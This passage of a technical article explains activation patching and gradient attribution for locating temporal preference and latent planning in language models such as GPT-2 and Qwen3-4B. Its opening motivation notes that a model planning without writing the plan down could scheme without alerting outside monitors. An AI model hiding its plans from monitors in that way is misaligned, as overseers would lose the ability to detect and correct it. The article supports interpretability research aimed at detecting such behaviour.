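# Locating the parts of a language model that carry planning and other dispositions: gradient attribution and activation patching

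## What is being located, and in what kind of network

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks and tries to restate them as algorithms a person can follow. One of its basic tasks is localization, which means finding the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Early targets in language models included factual recall and gendered pronouns. More recent work looks at behaviour that concerns the future, such as favouring a large payoff in ten years over a small one in six months, or choosing a word before writing the phrase that leads up to it. Both matter for safety. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, point out that a myopic system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges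 with Scale*, warn that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting outside monitors.

Researchers mostly use two families of methods to locate the parts of a language model that carry planning and other dispositions. Activation patching replaces one part's activation (the numbers that part computes on a given input) with its activation from a different input and measures the effect on the output. Gradient attribution uses calculus to estimate the effects of many such replacements at once.

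### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it has only 12 layers. Suppose its input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", and it makes that prediction at the last token, "to".

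The model looks up "to" in a table called the embedding matrix, which stores one vector per token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that every later block reads from and adds to. At this point the stream at "to" contains nothing about Mary or John.

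Each layer then applies an attention block and an MLP (a small feedforward network). The attention block consists of heads, 12 per layer in this model, and heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at "to" and compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix material from those positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

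$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. This copying is how "Mary" reaches the end of the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found three late-layer heads that put on average 59 percent of their attention on the correct name and write something that raises that name's score.

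The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number; these numbers are the neurons. It then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at "to" into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. That gap makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

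### Drawing the network as a graph

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream at "to" is the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP at that position. The unembedding is linear, so the logit difference also splits into one contribution per component. In an invented example, one head adds 2.5 to the Mary-minus-John difference, another subtracts 0.8, the MLPs add 0.9 and everything else adds 0.4, for a total of 3.0. However, the model rescales the stream before each block and before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if the analyst holds that scale fixed at its value in the run.

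These direct contributions leave out the effects a component has through later components. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, for example, matter mainly because their output changes where later heads attend. To capture such effects, researchers draw the model as a graph. The input to a block in layer 9 is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every component in the earlier layers, so each earlier component contributes its own share, which is drawn as an edge. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) notes that many works therefore draw edges between layers that are not adjacent, even though the software never computes these edges separately. In a toy model with one head per layer, each added layer doubles the number of routes through the graph. With two layers there are four routes, because information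 can go straight to the output, through either head alone, or through both.

A localization result is a subgraph of the network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write the network as $G = (V, E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, and a circuit as $C = (V_C, E_C)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. They describe circuits as the smallest subgraphs responsible for a task. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

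The researcher chooses what counts as a node. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied time preference in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. If each layer's whole attention output is one node and each MLP is another, that model has 72 candidates. A node can also be a single attention head or MLP neuron. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. If the researcher also wants to know where in the sentence a head acts, each head is a separate node at each token position, which gives 144 nodes per position.

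Smaller nodes are not necessarily more informative, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. One remedy is to train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that re-expresses activations as a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active on any given input. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of rhyme generation, describes a feature learned from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B that fires on words rhyming with "night" and also on the line break after the first line of a couplet. A whole layer cannot be labeled this clearly, but the feature belongs to an auxiliary network that only approximates the original.

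The layer where an effect appears can also depend on the type of node examined. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of gender bias in GPT-2 models. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers when they examined attention heads, but strongest in the word embeddings and the first layer when they examined individual coordinates of the hidden vectors. The two searches used different sentences, so node type was not the only thing that varied. Still, a claim about which layer carries the bias needs to specify the type of node.

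### Two senses of "planning-relevant"

The first sense is a disposition that bears on plans. Rios-Sialer and colleagues study temporal preference, by which they mean how far the timing of an outcome changes the value an agent places on it. They measure it with choices between two options, each a reward $r$ after a delay $t$, and model the agent as picking the option with the larger value of

$$V = \lambda(t) \cdot r$$

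where $\lambda(t)$ is the weight the agent gives to that delay. One of their prompts casts the model as the head of a household choosing between 20,000 dollars in 6 months and 500,000 dollars in 10 years. On this model an agent takes the later sum whenever its weight for 10 years is more than one twenty-fifth of its weight for 6 months. The answer is a single label, and the disposition is the tendency across many such prompts.

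Unlike that task, latent planning requires the model to prepare for a later word. Hanna and Ameisen use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs information about a noun it has not yet written. They set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of the later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word. The second condition excludes cases that would otherwise look like planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably have written the intervening word "is" anyway, so it did not work backwards from "Austin".

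The two senses involve different kinds of time. A preference concerns months and years in the situation the prompt describes, while latent planning concerns distance in the text, which can be as short as the gap between an article and its noun. A model could prefer larger, later payments without planning its sentences ahead, or the reverse, so finding the parts that carry one is no evidence about the other. Experiments measure a preference in the answer token and backward planning in the words before the planned one.

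### Probes, gradients and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in readable form. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained one probe per layer to tell short-term from long-term options, and accuracy rose from about 80 percent at the lowest layer to 99.2 percent at layer 26. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50 percent, so the signal is real, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning.

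A gradient score comes closer to measuring cause and effect. The gradient describes how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, and the method extrapolates from that small change to a full replacement. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call such scores correlational, which seems a little harsh, since the gradient comes from the model's actual computation. The weakness is the extrapolation, and in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways it fails and gives important parts a score near zero.

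In an intervention, the experimenter changes the model's input or one of its components and measures the effect on the output. In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. The experimenter can then keep "nurse" in the prompt but set a single component to the value it takes for "man". Any resulting change in the ratio must have come through that component.

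*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this distinction in its definitions for rhyming couplets. A layer and position hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there much better than at other positions. They are a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run aimed at another rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme.

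Even after choosing an intervention, researchers can mean different things by "located". They usually compare a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a matched corrupted prompt, which does not. A part is sufficient if patching its clean activation into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, and necessary if patching its corrupted activation into the clean run breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. Two heads that must work together to produce the right answer are each necessary but not sufficient, while two heads that can each produce it alone are each sufficient but not necessary. A part can also be merely involved, shifting the output somewhat without meeting either test. Some heads in GPT-2 small even make the correct name less likely.

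Neel Nanda, who introduced the gradient version of patching, regards sufficiency as much stronger evidence than "mattering". That seems right for finding where the model represents something. But necessity is more useful for switching a disposition off, because disabling a part achieves little if another part can substitute for it.

All of these results depend on which two prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that handle the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian version identifies the parts that handle the language. The comparison does not reveal parts that respond identically to both prompts, however much the model relies on them.

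### How the methods developed

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. Statisticians use it to separate a drug's direct effect from effects that run through an intermediary, such as the aspirin that patients take for a side effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediaries. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, which gave early support to the idea that a small part of the network might produce a behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which maps effects across layers and token positions. The method adds noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restores one internal state at a time to see which brings the fact back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered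 the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that site.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues moved from single sites to a whole mechanism, identifying 26 attention heads in seven classes that are together mostly responsible for the model choosing "Mary". They contributed path patching, which follows an effect along chosen edges, and three tests for a proposed circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Their task is still in use, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the right answer is a single token, which is easy to score. The search took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated it in 2023 with ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output, tries removing each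 edge in turn and discards those whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, though it failed in some other settings. The same year, Nanda's *Attribution Patching* used gradients to estimate every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. This takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, then applied the approximation to edges and recovered circuits better than the existing automated methods, including ACDC.

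## Turning a disposition into prompt pairs and a number

Before patching anything, researchers must write two prompts and choose a number to measure the change in output. This is fairly easy for the Mary and John sentences but harder for a preference, because neither answer is correct and two rewards can differ in many ways besides their timing.

### Building a pair of prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to find the parts of a model that turn a delay into a choice. The clean prompt should lead the model to take a later, larger reward, and the corrupted prompt should lead it to take a smaller one that comes sooner. Here is an invented first attempt:

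> Clean: Choose one. (A) 300 dollars in 2 years, a sound long-term investment. (B) 100 dollars in 2 weeks.
>
> Corrupted: You need cash urgently. Choose one. (A) 300 dollars in 2 years. (B) 100 dollars in 2 weeks.

Suppose the model answers A to the clean prompt and B to the corrupted one, but the prompts differ in length. The tenth token of one then doesn't correspond to the tenth token of the other. If the researcher copies activations position by position, the activation for "dollars" may replace the one for "years". A large effect could then mean only that the patch scrambled the sentence, in which case the search would find parts that track word position.

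Opening the clean prompt with "Choose one patiently" and the corrupted one with "Choose one urgently", and deleting the other commentary, fixes the length, provided both adverbs take up the same number of tokens. Now the danger is a keyword. Patching would highlight any part that responds to "urgently", even one that would respond the same way in a sentence about a fire alarm. So the researcher drops the adverbs and changes only the delay:

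> Clean: Choose one. (A) 300 dollars in 2 years. (B) 100 dollars in 2 weeks.
>
> Corrupted: Choose one. (A) 300 dollars in 9 years. (B) 100 dollars in 2 weeks.

The prompts now differ by a single digit. If the model still switches from A to B, the researcher can add a control that produces the same switch by cutting the larger reward from 300 to 110 dollars. Parts of the model that matter for both switches probably process numbers, compare the options or produce the answer. Parts that matter only when the delay changes are better candidates for time preference.

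Such tight control is harder to get in natural language. Rios-Sialer and colleagues wrote some pairs without time words, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" against "Culture-building and capability development", but those options differ in tone as well as in horizon. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) lists abstraction, urgency, strategic scope and reactive framing as features that can vary along with an answer's time horizon. Formal tasks such as logic problems are easier to control, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses corrupted prompts that change a fact or a rule but keep the format and length.

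The improved pair still has a flaw. The later reward comes first in both prompts, so a head that responds only to the first option would look like a head for patience. To counterbalance this, the researcher writes every pair a second time with the options reversed and compares the scores. A part that matters in only one order is responding to position. The labels must vary too, since A is still always the first option. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their gradient analysis with seven sets of labels, including numerals, X and Y, and a pair of symbols. An effect that persists across all of them is unlikely to come from a model's bias toward the letter A.

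Counterbalancing does not rule out a part that simply writes out whichever label the model has chosen. The answer changes from one label to the other in every version, so such a part will score highly throughout. Patching across versions can expose it. The researcher takes activations from a prompt where the later reward is B and the model picks it, then inserts them into a prompt where the later reward is A and the model picks the sooner one. The model's original answer is B in both prompts. A part that carries "later" should push the answer in the second prompt towards A, while a part that carries "B" should leave it unchanged.

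Even in a well-controlled pair, the choice of which token to change strongly affects which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried two corruptions of the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected three of the four heads that redirect later heads' attention, but only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the end. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, patching detected all three copying heads and none of the redirecting heads. Either experiment alone would have been misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes while exploring, to help identify what each part tracks, and broad changes when confirming a finished hypothesis.

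The phrasing shared by both prompts can also affect which parts the search finds. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that the model runs redundant algorithms for one task. But low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common its words were. The search again returned different circuits, yet these circuits worked on each other's inputs, and a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99 percent of their performance in all but the smallest model. The two results don't contradict each other, because changing word frequency is a milder change than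 using a new template. A researcher studying time preference should write several templates and test whether the parts found with one also work on the others.

### Checking that the model has the disposition

None of this helps if the model has no stable preference to locate, so before patching, the researcher should run all the prompts in both orders and with several sets of labels. The overall rate of patient choices can mislead, because a model that always picks the first option takes the later reward in exactly half of a counterbalanced set, which looks the same as indifference. A better measure is how often the model picks the same reward when only the order changes.

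Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B partly because its preference stayed stable under such changes. But when they added a deadline of a few years to the prompt, the model's choices depended heavily on option order. So the check has to use the same kind of prompt as the patching.

Researchers often discard the prompts that the model gets wrong. This is reasonable, since a behaviour that doesn't occur can't be traced, but it biases the sample. In a side task, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to classify goals as short-term or long-term and kept the 160 pairs out of 200 that it got right. Of the 40 rejected pairs, 25 were ambiguous. The other 15 clustered in a few kinds of goal, such as large-scale production and scholarly collecting ("catalog moon lore from old hill folk"). A subgraph found on the pairs they kept may not cover goals like those.

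Keeping only the prompts a model gets right can also hide a competing mechanism. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. On prompts the model gets right, the sound mechanisms outweigh the faulty ones, so a search limited to those prompts could easily miss the faulty ones.

With a preference, the equivalent filter keeps only the pairs where the model chooses the later reward in the clean run and the sooner one in the corrupted run. This removes every prompt on which the model chooses the later reward no matter how long the delay, and those prompts may be the best examples of its patience. Researchers should at least report how many pairs they dropped and why.

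### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Making all prompts the same length is the simplest solution when the task permits it. In the classification task, all 320 prompts had 34 tokens. But "8 months" and "5 centuries" may split into different numbers of tokens, and a study that tests many delays can't always avoid this.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues handled the problem with landmarks. Their longer prompts contain fixed headings such as CONSTRAINT and ACTION, which they located in both versions along with the option labels, rewards and times. Between two neighbouring landmarks they mapped positions in proportion:

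$$p' = a' + \frac{p - a}{b - a}\,(b' - a')$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the landmarks in the source prompt, $a'$ and $b'$ are their positions in the other prompt, and $p$ is the position of the token to map. If the landmarks are at 40 and 50 in the source prompt and at 40 and 55 in the other, token 44 maps to token 46.

This keeps each region of the prompt matched to its counterpart, but within a region it can still pair a number with a preposition. The extra tokens also shift the absolute position of every later token, and the model encodes position. It is safer to patch only at the last token before the answer, which the two prompts share, but the experiment then no longer shows where in the prompt the model picked up the delay.

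### Choosing how to corrupt

A rewritten prompt is only one way to create a contrast. The main alternatives are these:

- Gaussian noise. The researcher adds noise to the key tokens, as in causal tracing, typically with a spread three times that of normal embeddings. This needs no second prompt, but it also supplies no second answer. Noise on the "2" in "2 years" gives the model an unreadable delay, and it is unclear what a patient model should then choose. The strength matters as well: Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise a model can sometimes still recover the right answer.
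- Swapped tokens. The researcher replaces a key token with another of the same kind and length, as in the change from 2 years to 9.
- Matched counterfactuals. These extend the same idea to several words or a whole line, such as a new deadline, and keep the rest of the prompt fixed.
- Mean ablation. The researcher overwrites an activation with its average over a dataset. This removes whatever was specific to the prompt, including the rewards, the topic and the delay, so it can show that a part matters without showing that the part matters for time.

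Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare noise with swapped tokens. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they patched MLPs in groups of adjacent layers. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which had supported the earlier claim that these layers store facts. With swapped tokens the peak was barely visible, and across the settings they tried it was two to five times higher under noise. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapped tokens gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On a task about comparing years, the two methods identified mostly different heads, and those found with swapped tokens agreed better with previous work.

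Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, mainly because adding noise can push activations outside their normal range. That advice has held up, but the result still depends on the corruption used. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), a circuit found with carefully written counterfactuals reproduced 95 percent of the model's behaviour under that corruption but did poorly under zero and mean ablation.

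Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used a gradient method to find circuits for the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When they filled in the excluded edges with dataset averages, they got a circuit of 28 edges. With activations from corrupted prompts, they got 16. The reported overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) is 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. When they also combined the scores by median instead of sum, the circuit shrank to 10 edges and its overlap with the 28-edge circuit was 0.086, or three shared edges. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one. Méloux and colleagues advise varying the corruption and reporting how the circuit changes, which seems like the right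 response.

### Choosing the number

For a forced choice, the usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit for the later option's label minus the logit for the sooner option's. Alternatives include one label's logit, log-probability or probability, and how often the model makes a given choice across many sampled answers.

These metrics can rank the same parts very differently. Suppose a part adds 2 to the logit of the later option, and the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1. The table shows the effect of this addition from three starting points.

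| Change in | From a logit difference of −6 | From −1 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Raw logit of the later option | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Log-probability | +1.98 | +1.00 | +0.02 |
| Probability | +1.6 points | +46.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Most likely answer | no change | switches to later | no change |

The same part can have a decisive or negligible effect on the answer's probability, depending on what the rest of the model is doing. Log-probability barely changes once the answer is nearly certain. The sampled rate has the same problem as probability, plus sampling error. With 100 samples and a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which is too large for ranking hundreds of parts.

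Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss parts that work against an answer. Zhang and Nanda saw this with a head that lowers the correct name's score. After corruption the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. The head scored −0.022, which fell short of their detection cutoff of about −0.027, but they did detect it using the logit difference.

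They recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when metrics disagree. It cancels out the effect of parts that raise both labels equally, such as a head that raises the logits of all answer letters. But it can produce false positives. The corrupted run gives most of its probability to the wrong label, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its output will also raise the difference. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used raw logits in their gradient analysis for a related reason, to distinguish parts that promote an option from parts that suppress one. However, a raw logit also rises when a part boosts every label. The choice of metric can also affect the size of the circuit found. In the memorization study, switching from the logit difference to the logit of the memorized token alone increased the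 circuit from 141 edges to 332.

Some dispositions appear only in longer text and can't be identified from a single token. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied refusal by adding to a model's activations a direction that changed whether it refused. They took a complete recorded response and, at each position, compared the logits of the tokens that the altered and unaltered models would have written next. They skipped positions where both models would have written the same token and averaged over the rest. This gives a continuous score for the whole response, but differences in style count as much as differences in substance.

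### When the clean and corrupted runs barely differ

To compare pairs, researchers usually divide the effect of a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $y$ is the logit difference. Suppose a patch raises $y$ by 0.5. If the gap is 5, recovery is 0.1. If the gap is 0.2, the same change gives 2.5, as if one part had restored the behaviour two and a half times over.

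A few such pairs can dominate an average. If nine pairs have a gap of 5 and one has a gap of 0.2, the mean recovery is 0.34, more than three times the typical value. Dividing the average change by the average gap gives 0.11, which is much closer to the recovery in most pairs.

Wu and colleagues traced some alarming results to this cause. For one sentence in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had a normalised error of 0.267, where zero means a perfect match with the full model's behaviour. When they allowed more edges, the error rose to around 80. Across their samples, extreme values usually occurred when the gap was near zero, and the error before division tended to be smaller in those samples. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem in arithmetic, using a metric from earlier work that divided by the corrupted run's probability of the right answer. Swapping tokens made that probability tiny,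 which produced a very large peak.

The common fix is to discard pairs with small gaps. Rios-Sialer and colleagues dropped about 2 percent of their data this way in the gradient analysis. But this introduces another selection effect. A small gap in the invented pair means moving the reward from 2 years to 9 hardly affected the model, so the remaining pairs describe the model only where timing made a difference. Researchers should fix the cutoff before they see any patching scores, and check that the ranking of parts holds under a different cutoff.

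## Activation patching: measuring the effect of one part

With a prompt pair and a metric, a researcher can test a part of the model by replacing its activation. Take the earlier pair in which the larger reward arrives after 2 years (clean) or 9 years (corrupted), and suppose the part is layer 24's attention output at the last token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its activations and record the logit difference.
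2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and do the same.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 24's attention output at the last token, overwrite that vector with the one stored in step 1, then let the model continue as usual.
4. Read the new logit difference and compare it with the first two.
5. Repeat for every other part of interest and every other prompt pair, then average.

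Up to the patch in step 3, the model computes the same activations as in the ordinary corrupted run. Later parts then compute their outputs from a mix of clean and corrupted activations, so the measured effect includes the patched part's influence on them.

This version is denoising, because it puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. For noising, the researcher reruns the clean prompt in step 3 and inserts the corrupted activation. The notation $\text{do}(a = v)$, borrowed from causal inference, means forcing the activation $a$ to the value $v$ whatever the model would have computed. With $y(x)$ for the logit difference on prompt $x$, the two effects are:

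$$\text{denoising effect} = y(x_{\text{corr}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{clean}})) - y(x_{\text{corr}})$$

$$\text{noising effect} = y(x_{\text{clean}}) - y(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{corr}}))$$

Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the noising effect. This works for finding influential edges, but it removes the sign, which shows whether an edge supports or opposes an answer. Keeping the sign is better when studying a disposition.

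### Recovery and disruption

Dividing each effect by the clean-corrupted gap, $y(x_{\text{clean}}) - y(x_{\text{corr}})$, gives recovery for denoising and disruption for noising. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one, so the gap is 5.0. Denoising a part brings the corrupted run up to 0.5, and noising the same part brings the clean run down to 1.0. Then:

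$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0.5 - (-2.0)}{5.0} = 0.5 \qquad \text{disruption} = \frac{3.0 - 1.0}{5.0} = 0.4$$

If each part contributed to the logit difference independently of the others, denoising a part would add exactly what noising it takes away. Here the two scores differ slightly, so other parts must be responding to the change.

The denoised run has switched to the later reward, since 0.5 is positive. The noised run still chooses the later reward, since 1.0 is also positive. The answer changes in only one of the runs mostly because zero is closer to −2.0 than to 3.0, so recovery has to exceed only 0.4 to change the answer, while disruption has to exceed 0.6. A researcher who counted only changed answers would see a large difference between the two runs, even though the part's recovery and disruption scores are nearly the same.

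Recovery and disruption usually fall between 0 and 1, but the formulas allow values outside that range. Recovery is negative when a part's clean activation favours the sooner reward more than its corrupted activation does. A patch can also overshoot and score above 1.

### Why the two directions can disagree

Suppose an impatient model waits for the larger reward if it comes in 2 weeks, but not if it comes in 9 weeks, 2 years or 9 years. One head carries the number to the last token and another carries the unit. The clean prompt has "2 weeks" and the corrupted prompt has "9 years". Restoring only the number gives "2 years", and restoring only the unit gives "9 weeks", so neither patch recovers the patient answer. But corrupting either head in the clean run removes the patient answer, because the two heads form an AND gate in which both are needed.

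Suppose instead that each head carries the whole delay and can trigger the patient answer alone, as in an OR gate. Restoring one head fully recovers the patient answer, and corrupting one has no effect because the other still triggers it.

The table gives the scores for ideal gates, along with a case where two parts simply add equal amounts.

| How the two parts combine | Recovery, restoring one | Disruption, corrupting one | Either score, patching both |
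|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Denoising alone misses both inputs to an AND gate, and noising alone misses both inputs to an OR gate. The second mistake is probably more common in automated searches. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of these searches use noising, so they tend to leave out redundant parts.

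Chen and colleagues tested the distinction on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They searched with both noising and denoising, and labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two edges leading into the same part. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. For ADDER edges, removing a second edge added substantially to the damage. OR edges almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges typically joined heads with different functions.

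That fits the theory well, but the labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising results and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues kept about the same number of edges in both searches to address this.

When the behavior being studied is a preference, "clean" is only a label. In the "2 weeks" example, the model gives the patient answer only if both heads carry clean values, and the impatient answer if either carries a corrupted one. Relabeling "9 years" as the clean prompt turns this AND gate into an OR gate. The experiments don't change, but every recovery score becomes a disruption score and vice versa.

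Rios-Sialer and colleagues faced this problem when they patched Qwen3-4B on the goal-classification task. They denoised twice, first with the short-term prompt as clean and then with the long-term prompt. Because the model might represent the two horizons differently, they treated the results as two separate recoveries rather than as the sufficiency and necessity of a single circuit. This seems right, since anyone who claims a head is "sufficient" should say which answer it is sufficient for.

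### Reading the results

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate their advice with an imaginary two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover the completion, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does recover it, because the stored value comes from a run in which the head and both embeddings were clean.

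Earlier parts can still matter when a late part has a high recovery score. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, which is a set of parts that all the relevant information passes through at some stage. High disruption, by contrast, implies that the part belongs to the circuit.

Exploring a model and confirming a proposed circuit require different patches as well as different prompts. To explore, a researcher patches one part at a time across the model and looks for large effects. To confirm a circuit, the researcher patches many parts at once, for example by corrupting everything outside the circuit and checking that the model still shows the behaviour. High scores for single parts can't replace this check because they don't show how the parts combine.

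Some of their other advice concerns partial effects:

- Real circuits rarely restore exactly 100 percent of the behaviour, so the share recovered needs to be weighed against the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80 percent from 1 percent of the parts more impressive than 90 percent from 10 percent.
- A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer can appear to recover everything while containing only half of the helpful parts. They call this an unsolved problem.
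- A low disruption score may come from self-repair, in which later parts compensate for the damage.
- Metrics are cheap to compute compared with running the model, so it makes sense to record several for every patch and see where they disagree.

A researcher should also check that the effect depends on the content of the patch and isn't just the model reacting to an unusual vector. *Where's the Plan?* includes a good control for this, using rhyming couplets in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line with one from a prompt with a different rhyme redirected up to 96 percent of completions. Replacing it with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, redirected almost none.

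### Choosing what to patch

Patching a layer's whole attention output replaces everything its heads add to the residual stream at the chosen positions, and patching its MLP output does the same for the MLP. Both leave the rest of the stream alone, so a large effect is evidence that the layer is involved. Patching a single head is more specific but can miss heads that work together. In *Where's the Plan?*, no single head had a measurable effect, but five heads patched together did.

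When effects are weak, researchers can patch several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. The layers may have jointly done something that none could do alone, as in an AND gate, or the joint patch may have stopped corrupted information from entering partway through the window. In either case, the result measures the effect of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

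The choice of position matters as much as the choice of part. If patching a head at all positions has a large effect, the head matters somewhere in the prompt. To find out where, the researcher can patch one position at a time, but this takes much more computation. In the classification task, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched attention and MLP outputs at the last token, then repeated the experiment with all 34 positions patched together.

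Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large units such as the residual stream, moving to smaller ones, and finally testing which parts affect each other. This order is efficient, but patching the residual stream requires particular care.

### Why residual-stream curves are easy to misread

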